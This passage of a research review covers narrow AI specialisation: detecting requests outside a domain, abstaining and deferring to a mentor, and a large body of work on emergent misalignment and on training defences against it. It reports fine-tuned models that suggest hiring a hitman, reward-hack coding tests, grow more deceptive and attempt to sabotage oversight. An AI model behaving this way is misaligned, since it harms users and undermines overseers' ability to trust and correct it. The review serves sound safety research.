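The researchers compared this with a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on the permitted domain and checks how much more probable a request is under the copy than under the original. The table gives the percentage of permitted texts that each method wrongly flags when it catches 95 per cent of texts outside the domain.

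| Permitted texts, and what the detector should reject | Feature method, 2B / 9B | Fine-tuned copy, 2B / 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; short passages from a reasoning test | 3 / 5 | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| Newsgroup posts; film reviews | 62 / 34 | 0.7 / 1.7 |
| One category of news; the other three (average) | 36 / 47 | 73 / 75 |
| 150 kinds of request to an assistant; other requests | 83 / 48 | 56 / 64 |

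When the topics were far apart, the new method often worked well, but the fine-tuned copy worked better. The new method did much better at separating categories of news, but its error rate was still far above the 2 per cent in the worked example.

The last test, CLINC150, most closely resembles a real assistant's traffic. At the smaller model's error rate, the Python company would refuse about 825,000 of its 990,000 legitimate requests. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to separate so many specific tasks, and suggest that the larger model did better because it can represent finer distinctions.

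Some errors came from the labels. A detector trained on business news accepted an article about Intel's profits that the dataset classed as science and technology, and a person might well have done the same. The Python company would constantly get requests that fit two domains, such as a customer's question about the tax rule that a program has to apply.

### Abstaining and asking for help

Older research examined when a system can guarantee that it will decline to answer instead of guessing. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a learner that must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", after which it is given the right answer. Over the whole run, the probability that it ever gives an answer off by more than ε must be at most δ, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must be limited.

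In their example, a bar has *n* regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The learner has to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. It starts with every pair of troublemaker and peacemaker, and answers only when all the remaining pairs give the same prediction. Otherwise it says "I don't know", sees what happens, and rules out the pairs that predicted wrongly. With ten customers there are 90 pairs, so it can say "I don't know" at most 89 times, and it never makes a wrong prediction.

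This guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the guest lists, but it assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. If two customers start fights, all the remaining pairs may agree on a wrong prediction. A learner that must never be wrong may also have to abstain very often. For some simple rules involving *n* yes-or-no facts, the number of abstentions can grow like 2^(n/2), while a learner that is free to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes. With 40 facts, that is roughly a million abstentions compared with at most 41 mistakes.

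Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extended the idea to agents. Their agent considers many models of how the world might work and gives each a probability. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of its belief, and chooses the plan π with the best worst case among them:

π = argmax_π min_ν V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the reward it expects from the plan if model ν is true. If a mentor, such as a trusted person, seems likely to do much better than this worst case, the agent lets the mentor choose the next action.

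The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w).

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. Another of its models is identical except that all reward stops forever once E happens, and c is that model's initial probability divided by w. No observation can refute this second model until E has happened. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model in its set and therefore avoids E or defers to the mentor. This works even if the designers can't describe E.

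If c · w is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the guarantee is 99 per cent. If β is only 0.99, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and almost never asks for help.

These results assume that the agent's hypotheses include both the true world and the mentor's way of acting, and that the agent could recognise E with limited computation. People must also trust the mentor not to cause E. The results about reward and requests hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. Nobody has a practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

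*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help and does not reason over whole models of the world. The paper proves that, in general, such an agent must either keep asking for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if actions that are safe in one situation are nearly as safe in similar ones, and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, both the extra risk from using the agent instead of the mentor and the rate of requests for help fall towards zero.

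### What is unfamiliar to a general model?

All these guarantees depend on a way to tell which situations resemble earlier ones. This is hard for a general model because, after broad pretraining, little is clearly new to it. The model's own judgement is an unreliable substitute. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases.

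Shaheen and Mendelson avoid the problem by comparing requests with examples from the permitted domain instead of with everything the model has learned. This gives "unfamiliar" a workable meaning, unlike the permitted examples, but safety depends more on whether a request is unlike anything in training. A domain detector would make the Python assistant refuse a request for a recipe, even though recipes are familiar to the model. It would accept a request to repair an unusual chemical plant's control software if the code were in Python, even though that task may be unlike anything in training and is where the assistant most needs to ask for help.

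### Bounded competence as a safety property

Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is safer to build a model that has no competence outside its domain. They take the name from monotropism, a theory that autistic people concentrate their attention on fewer interests. Their argument starts from the expected harm of wrong answers:

expected harm = Σ P(d) × ε(d) × H(d),

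where P(d) is the probability that a question belongs to domain d, ε(d) is the model's error rate there, and H(d) is the harm that an error does. A model that is nearly always right in one domain and refuses everywhere else makes almost every term zero.

Their example, Mini-Enedina, has only 37.5 million weights. They trained it from scratch on 60,000 computer-generated problems about how rotating shafts bend under load. On 6,000 similar problems, all its answers had the right structure and passed automatic numerical checks, although it failed to stop correctly on 15 per cent of the hardest problems. When asked about history, literature or general physics, it repeated itself incoherently.

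Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that this is incompetence rather than refusal. They argue that a user would notice it at once, whereas a general model's mistakes can look convincing. This is an advantage when a person reads the answer, but not when another program acts on it automatically. Questions just outside the domain are also more dangerous than questions about history. A question about a shaft made of an unusual material might well get a neatly formatted wrong answer, and the published tests don't cover such cases. The researchers also say that the edges of a domain are often fuzzy.

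They also did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model fine-tuned on the same problems, so it is unclear whether narrow training made Mini-Enedina more reliable. Their formula counts only wrong answers, so it does not measure the potential for misuse, which depends on correct ones. Mini-Enedina is safe from most misuse because people can do little harm with shaft calculations, but a model that was just as narrowly competent in virology would be far more dangerous.

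## Does narrow training produce narrow behaviour?

Mini-Enedina can do little harm outside its domain because it can do almost nothing there. But a Python assistant fine-tuned from a general model keeps much of that model's ability in other subjects. The company would naturally expect training on code not to change how the assistant behaves in those subjects.

Narrow training does not always produce narrow behaviour. In February 2025, researchers reported that a model they had fine-tuned only on flawed code began to recommend crimes and to say that AI should enslave people. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the wishes or interests of the people a system is supposed to serve. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a survey failed to predict the result.

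### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment and several later ones. They used 6,000 programming requests. None mentioned security, and every answer consisted of code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. For example, when a user asked for a function to copy a file, the function in the answer also gave everyone on the computer permission to read, change and run the copy.

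The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on these examples. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new programming requests, which the original model rarely did.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers to each question, and GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. By the usual convention, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish doesn't count. The fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned 20 per cent of the time, and the original model's never were. One answer advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. Another suggested that a bored user try expired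 medicines from the medicine cabinet.

The 20 per cent figure is high partly because the researchers chose the eight questions for their interesting answers. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

The effect was stronger in more capable models. The rate of misaligned answers on the selected questions rose to about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers asked for responses written as Python strings, even in models that had seemed unaffected. This is a concern for the Python company, because its assistant would regularly write Python.

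### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways at once, so Betley and colleagues trained several comparison models to find out which part of the training mattered.

| Training | Result | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of requests, answered with secure code | No similar misalignment | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for a security class | No similar misalignment | The insecure code has this effect by itself |
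| Compliance with harmful requests | The model obeys harmful requests but isn't broadly misaligned | The model has merely stopped refusing |
| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger, such as a particular word | Misaligned only when the trigger is present | The training has damaged the model's behaviour everywhere |

The security-class result is the most informative because the code is the same and only the reason for writing it differs. An assistant that secretly adds a flaw to someone's program looks malicious, while one that provides a flawed example for a class is being helpful. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model generalizes from the intention its training examples imply.

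A company could test a model like the one in the trigger experiment on thousands of ordinary questions, find nothing wrong, and release it.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, one with no safety or instruction training. It answered everything with code, so they placed their questions inside a small web application that it had to complete. It often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, so safety training can't be the sole cause of the misalignment. The rates of misaligned answers are less reliable, because a harmful message inside a program can also count as insecure code.

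One attempt to reproduce the security-class control in a smaller model failed. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of the data. The models trained on unexplained insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the same code with an educational purpose. The expected difference was absent and perhaps reversed. The first training step did, as expected, push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no innocent explanation. The case for implied intention therefore rests mainly on results from larger models.

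### Bad advice and bad numbers

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics or science. Each subject made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did. Correct advice on the same subjects did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones, and a person checking the data would be more likely to miss them.

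Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on lists of numbers. To create the data, they told a model to be evil, had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, and then removed the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions imitated the format of the training data.

In all these experiments, a language model wrote the bad answers, usually because someone had instructed it to. The fine-tuned model might therefore be picking up the hidden instruction from the style of those answers. Wang and colleagues avoided this possibility by training o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. The reward is a single number with no style to copy, but the model still became broadly misaligned.

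Evidence from training on human-written answers is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that such data produced broad misalignment only when the model had also become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned before training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on the answers to chemistry questions that users of a question-and-answer website had rated highest, and another set on those rated lowest. Both sets became broadly misaligned, although the low-rated answers had the larger effect. Some of the change may therefore come from losing earlier safety training, which can also happen with harmless data.

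A few bad examples in a large dataset seem to matter less. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o became misaligned when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code, three-quarters of the examples had to be bad. The Python company could probably leave some sloppy programs in its training data without causing the effect.

### Why the broad solution wins

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues show that such a model is possible, but that ordinary training doesn't produce it because a broadly misaligned model fits the medical data better.

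Researchers first fine-tuned a model on 6,000 bad medical answers. The model then gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not confine the bad behaviour to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only one-sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to eliminate the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

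What worked was a KL penalty, which punishes a model for changing its output probabilities on chosen inputs. The researchers trained the model to minimise

L_medical + λ × KL_other.

L_medical is the ordinary training loss on the bad medical answers. KL_other measures how far the model's output probabilities on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and λ is the weight on KL_other. With a large λ, the model gave bad answers to as many as 65 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to none of the general ones.

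A smaller λ sometimes only hid the misalignment. The model seemed fine on general questions, but scaling up the changes that fine-tuning had made to its weights brought the misaligned answers back. This did not happen with the models trained with a large λ.

The researchers then compared the broad and narrow solutions in two ways:

- **Efficiency** is how low a loss a solution reaches for a given size of change to the model. They scaled each solution's weight changes up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data at each size.
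- **Stability** is how well a solution survives disturbance. If x is the learned change and y is random noise at right angles to it, they replaced x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy and measured how quickly the loss rose as ε grew. With ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y.

The broad solution reached a lower loss on the medical data, even when each solution had its best size, and it got worse more slowly as the noise increased. The loss comparison is slightly biased towards the broad solution, because a model trained with an extra penalty usually does worse on its original task. A further experiment avoids this problem. When the researchers took models that had already learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty, and continued training on the same medical data, the models became broadly misaligned again.

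Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice many times with different learning-rate schedules. Among runs that fitted the data equally well, none behaved notably better than the others on general questions. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted its narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere.

### An imperfect gate

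It is still odd that a model gets better at giving bad medical advice by becoming bad in general. One hypothesis, raised in discussion of Soligo and colleagues' results, is that a model that misbehaves only on medical questions needs an internal test of whether a question is medical, while a model that always misbehaves does not.

For each training answer, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that answer. This punishes confident errors severely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the gate fails to recognise 2 per cent of medical questions, and that the model then gives the trained answer a probability of only 0.001. Compared with a model that gives every trained answer a probability close to 1, this adds

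0.02 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.14

to the average loss. Always misbehaving avoids that cost. It also has no cost of its own, because the training data contain no questions on which the model ought to behave well.

Language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so a gate might rarely fail outright. But it could still add to the training loss when it is unsure. A question about a sore jaw, for example, might be medical or dental. If the model is 95 per cent sure that the question is medical, it can give the bad answer a probability of only about 0.95, for a loss of −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.05. If the hypothesis is right, a narrowly misaligned model will be less confident in its bad advice when a question is less clearly medical, which researchers could check.

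On this account, the KL penalty works because it raises the training loss of a model that misbehaves everywhere. The hypothesis does not explain why a model would treat bad medical advice and praise for dictators as the same kind of thing.

### Personas

Wang and colleagues attribute the broad misbehaviour to what the model learned about bad characters in pretraining. Its training text includes villains, swindlers and sarcastic commentators, and one way to predict their words is to represent what kind of person is speaking. A villain is likely both to give bad medical advice and to want to rule the world. If fine-tuning on one trait strengthens the model's representation of such a character, which Wang and colleagues call a persona, the model also shows the character's other traits.

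To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then added or subtracted each of the most likely candidates while the model ran. They named the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. References to a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of the reasoning models that had learned to give wrong answers.

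In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four smaller models with published weights and found similar features. When they strengthened a single feature, as many as 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found stories about villains and domination.

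Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. He or she gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked the shared component throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random component of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared component to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

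This is good evidence that the effect works through a structure already in the model. But blocking that structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment did not separate the effect from that behaviour. The experiment also covered only one model, which had already been through instruction training, so the structure may have formed then rather than in pretraining.

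### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and weakens as prompts become less like the training data. They dispute the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona.

They gave 822 prompts from real conversations to a model before fine-tuning and recorded its internal activity. They then measured each prompt's distance from the average activity for the training prompts:

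distance = 1 − cosine similarity.

After harmful fine-tuning, the models gave the most harmful replies to the prompts that had been closest to the training data. Closeness was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts did not already tend to draw more harmful replies.

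Li and colleagues grouped prompts with similar distances, plotted the average for each group, and reported the layer of each model where the relationship was strongest. These choices probably make individual replies look more predictable than they are. Using a different method, Zhang and colleagues could predict between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in harmfulness from activity recorded before fine-tuning.

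Li and colleagues also rewrote training data in a new format while keeping its content. They turned requests for medical advice into requests for short functions that return the same bad advice, and turned the insecure code into conversations about programming. These changes reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5 per cent on average. If the models had simply learned from the content that they were evil, changing the format should have had less effect.

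Li and colleagues disagree most sharply with the claim that models trained on different harmful datasets all share one internal direction for misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had found that such models converged on nearly the same direction, but Li and colleagues found this only when the datasets had a similar format. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was about −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

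Finally, they compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to act evil. The fine-tuned models became less harmful as prompts got further from the training data, while on average the instructed models did not. But the instruction's effect varied widely across the four models. In one, it produced almost exactly the same pattern as fine-tuning, and in another it produced the opposite pattern.

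The two accounts are compatible to some extent. A model could have learned a villainous persona in pretraining, and fine-tuning could make it adopt that persona most readily in situations that resemble the training data. Betley and colleagues' results with Python strings and number sequences fit this well. Li and colleagues' evidence does count against a single switch that makes a model equally bad everywhere. For the Python company, distance from the training data is useful but not very reassuring, since customers' requests would mostly be close to that data.

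### Does the effect replicate?

Many groups have reproduced emergent misalignment, but it is less consistent than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences instead of the original eight questions. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the other 12, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and those were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task.

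Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. The bad advice made the model misaligned. About 40 good examples seemed to reverse this, and more bad advice then had no effect. But the good answers in the data were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could make the model misaligned again. They also did not find a sudden internal change that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. Their results cast more doubt on claims that misalignment can be quickly reversed or detected from internal changes than on the finding that narrow training can cause it.

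The most systematic comparison is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code got no credit for writing malware. For each behaviour they calculated

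shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now always misbehaves.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
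| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, the shifts were close to zero, so the test questions were not causing the bad behaviour. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, they found no clear relationship with model size, but the two studies used different data. Insecure code had a weak effect here too. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, although it made the models more discriminatory.

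The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, but this is weak evidence that recent training makes models more robust. Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive, and its average shift is low because little else changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B changed little because their fine-tuning method adjusts only selected parts of a network and, given this model's unusual design, missed many of the relevant ones. Li and colleagues did produce emergent misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B, another 2026 model, and found the same relationship with distance in that model.

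Researchers have repeated the basic effect and the distance result on 2026 models, though the results varied widely in strength. The security-class control, the KL experiment and most of the evidence for personas come from models released in 2025 or earlier. None of these studies fine-tuned the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### Cheating in training

Reward hacking is a more realistic risk than fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which nobody would deliberately do to a commercial assistant. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated, as the Python assistant would if it edited its own tests. Developers may reward such cheating without noticing.

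Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, so testing with those questions alone would not have revealed that it had become more deceptive, made up more false information, and was more likely to sabotage oversight. The "toxic persona" feature was also more active than before.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage. Later safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an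 agent.

This result is more worrying than the insecure-code result, because no one supplied examples of sabotage or malice. The researchers made sure the model had information on how to cheat, so the result isn't entirely natural. It is still directly relevant to the Python company, because a specialist trained very heavily on automatic tests has more chances to learn to exploit their flaws.

### Removing refusals

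Removing a restriction in one domain can weaken restrictions elsewhere. A security firm, for instance, might want a model that answers questions about hacking but still refuses other dangerous requests. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tried to stop two small models from refusing one kind of request. They collected the models' own refusals and trained the models to make those refusals less likely, without showing them any harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of requests that one of the models, Mistral-7B, refused.

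| Subject of request | Original model | After removing cybersecurity refusals | After removing safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Medicine and law | 46 | 40 | 17 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 |

The cybersecurity change stayed fairly narrow, apart from a large drop in safety refusals, but the safety change spread to nearly everything. Some spread was to be expected because "safety" is a very broad category, but that doesn't easily explain why the model became so much more willing to answer requests about bias. Mushtaq and colleagues found that the most affected subjects tended to be those the model represented similarly to the target, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results on distance.

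These models had become more willing to comply with harmful requests, but they had not necessarily begun to volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. In Betley and colleagues' controls, that second behaviour distinguished emergent misalignment from lost refusals. Mushtaq and colleagues use the same name for both, but a company would need to test for them separately.

### Spread without new abilities

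In all these experiments a tendency spread, with little sign that any ability spread too. GPT-4o could already explain what a hitman was, and training it on insecure code made it more likely to mention murder without giving it new information about the subject. The persona experiments support this, because researchers could make a model misaligned by changing its internal activations while it ran, without giving it new information.

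Direct tests show that a model's behaviour can change considerably while its abilities stay nearly the same. In Domingues and colleagues' comparison, six of the eight models changed by less than two percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, even though the behaviour of most of them shifted considerably. After Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals, scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 1.1 points. They had chosen versions of the models that kept their general ability, so this figure shows only that such a result is possible.

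The results don't perfectly separate misalignment from loss of ability. Ministral-3-14B's behaviour shifted the most, and it also lost the most ability. A model that has forgotten a fact may give a false answer that a judge counts as misaligned.

Still, abilities and tendencies are separate enough that training with a badly designed reward could lead even one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models to deceive customers.

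## Can bad generalization be blocked without losing good generalization?

Developers can build several defences into fine-tuning, including the KL penalty that kept bad medical advice from spreading in Soligo and colleagues' experiment. If some of the programs in the Python company's training data contain security flaws, the company would want a defence that stops the assistant from becoming malicious in other subjects but still lets it learn to write code the way the company wants.

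Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences for companies that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. A good defence had to prevent misaligned answers to general questions, let the model learn both the narrow task and harmless tasks, and keep its answers coherent. Learning the narrow task matters even when the task is giving bad advice, because a defence that blocks it may be preventing all learning.

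### How the defences work

Soligo and colleagues applied the KL penalty to subjects outside the training domain, whereas Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training examples, where it works directly against what the customer wants to teach.

A penalty on distance in feature space limits changes in the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. It adds λ‖x − x₀‖² to the training loss, where x and x₀ are the activations of the model being trained and the original model on the same text, taken at every fifth layer.

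Preventive steering pushes the model towards bad behaviour during training. Researchers first ask the model the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful. The difference between the model's average activations under the two instructions is an "evil" vector, which the researchers add to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The model can then fit the bad examples without changing its weights to produce those activations itself. The researchers stop adding the vector when training ends.

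Inoculation prompting uses a system prompt to limit bad generalization. During training, the prompt reads "You are an evil, malicious assistant", and the developer removes it afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without it.

The fifth defence mixes ordinary questions and good answers into the training data, in this case an extra 5 per cent. Kaczér and colleagues also tried choosing these examples by a score,

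s = (L_mis − L_orig) / (L_orig + ε),

where L_orig is the original model's loss on an answer, L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer much less likely than the original model does, so training on it should push against misalignment. They left out refusals, which scored highly but made the trained models less coherent.

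### Results on the four tests

The table gives percentages for the smaller model. The first three columns are averages over the four harmful datasets. The last column shows how well the model learned a harmless kind of algebra in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained domain | Incoherent answers to general questions | Swapped algebra solved |
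|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 36 | 18 | 34 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Feature distance | 19 | 36 | 18 | 34 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 23 | 4 | 35 |
| Inoculation prompting | 12 | 35 | 14 | 36 |
| General data, chosen at random | 2.2 | 36 | 18 | 34 |
| General data, chosen by score | 1.0 | 36 | 13 | 36 |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the new algebra because it kept pulling the symbols back to their usual meanings. It did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. The penalty may therefore interfere mainly with tasks that contradict what the model already knows.

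Preventive steering had the lowest rate of general misalignment, but it interfered with the narrow task, especially in the larger model, where it cut bad medical answers from 64 to 3 per cent. It also failed in a small test of reinforcement learning. A model with 3 billion weights improved from 66 to 91 per cent on school mathematics under ordinary training, but did not improve with mild steering and fell to 38 per cent with strong steering. A likely reason is that the model learns from its own attempts in reinforcement learning, and steering makes those attempts worse.

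Inoculation prompting worked much better in the larger model, where it reduced general misalignment from about 30 per cent to 4.5 per cent. Adding selected general data worked equally well and interfered less with the narrow task. Overall, the selected data gave the best results, and adding them required few extra resources. Most of the figures come from single runs, so small differences between defences mean little.

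### Blocking particular features

Another approach restrains only the internal features that underlie the misbehaviour. In concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, researchers identify directions in a model's activity that correspond to unwanted concepts and remove them throughout training, so that the model cannot learn to rely on them. Nadaf similarly blocked the shared persona component, but this also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

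Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, select the features automatically and penalise them instead of deleting them:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it becomes broadly misaligned, and use a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity changed most.
2. Strengthen each candidate in the original model to see whether misaligned answers appear, and reverse the change in the misaligned copy to see whether they become rarer.
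3. Keep the 20 features that have the strongest effects without making the text incoherent.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy with a penalty on those features.

For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's activity in the model during training and z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature, so the model is free to change in other ways.

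After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers to 40 per cent of general prompts. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 per cent. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were then incoherent. The same 20 features also worked for other training data. Across six domains, a fairly strong penalty cut general misalignment by 93 per cent, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4 per cent. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison, this was a better trade-off than KL penalties, inoculation prompting or preventive steering.

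These results come from a single pass through the training data. When the researchers trained for several more passes, the misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, which the penalty did not reach, so its return did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalty. Restoring the original activity at the penalised layer eliminated the misalignment, so the model was apparently using other features at or before that layer. A new search found some of them, and penalising these as well as the original set kept misalignment lower.

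This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' finding that a broadly misaligned model fits bad medical data better than a narrowly misaligned one. As long as the training data favour the broad solution, a fixed list of forbidden features blocks only some of the ways a model can learn it. The Python company would have to keep testing during training, because a good result after one pass would not guarantee one after five.

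### Harm confined to certain contexts

By design, a model that passes all four of Kaczér and colleagues' tests still gives bad medical advice, so these defences limit where harm appears but don't necessarily remove it. Inoculation prompting also links the bad behaviour to an instruction, so a user who gives a similar instruction may bring it back.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts, to do things such as mention goblins or praise the user before solving a problem. They measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt than under others. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while behaviour learned under some more unusual prompts stayed confined to them.

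Their explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so training under a prompt that evokes something close to this persona changes the model's behaviour under all prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity under each prompt was from its activity under the default prompt. Greater distance correlated with narrower learned behaviour, at 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

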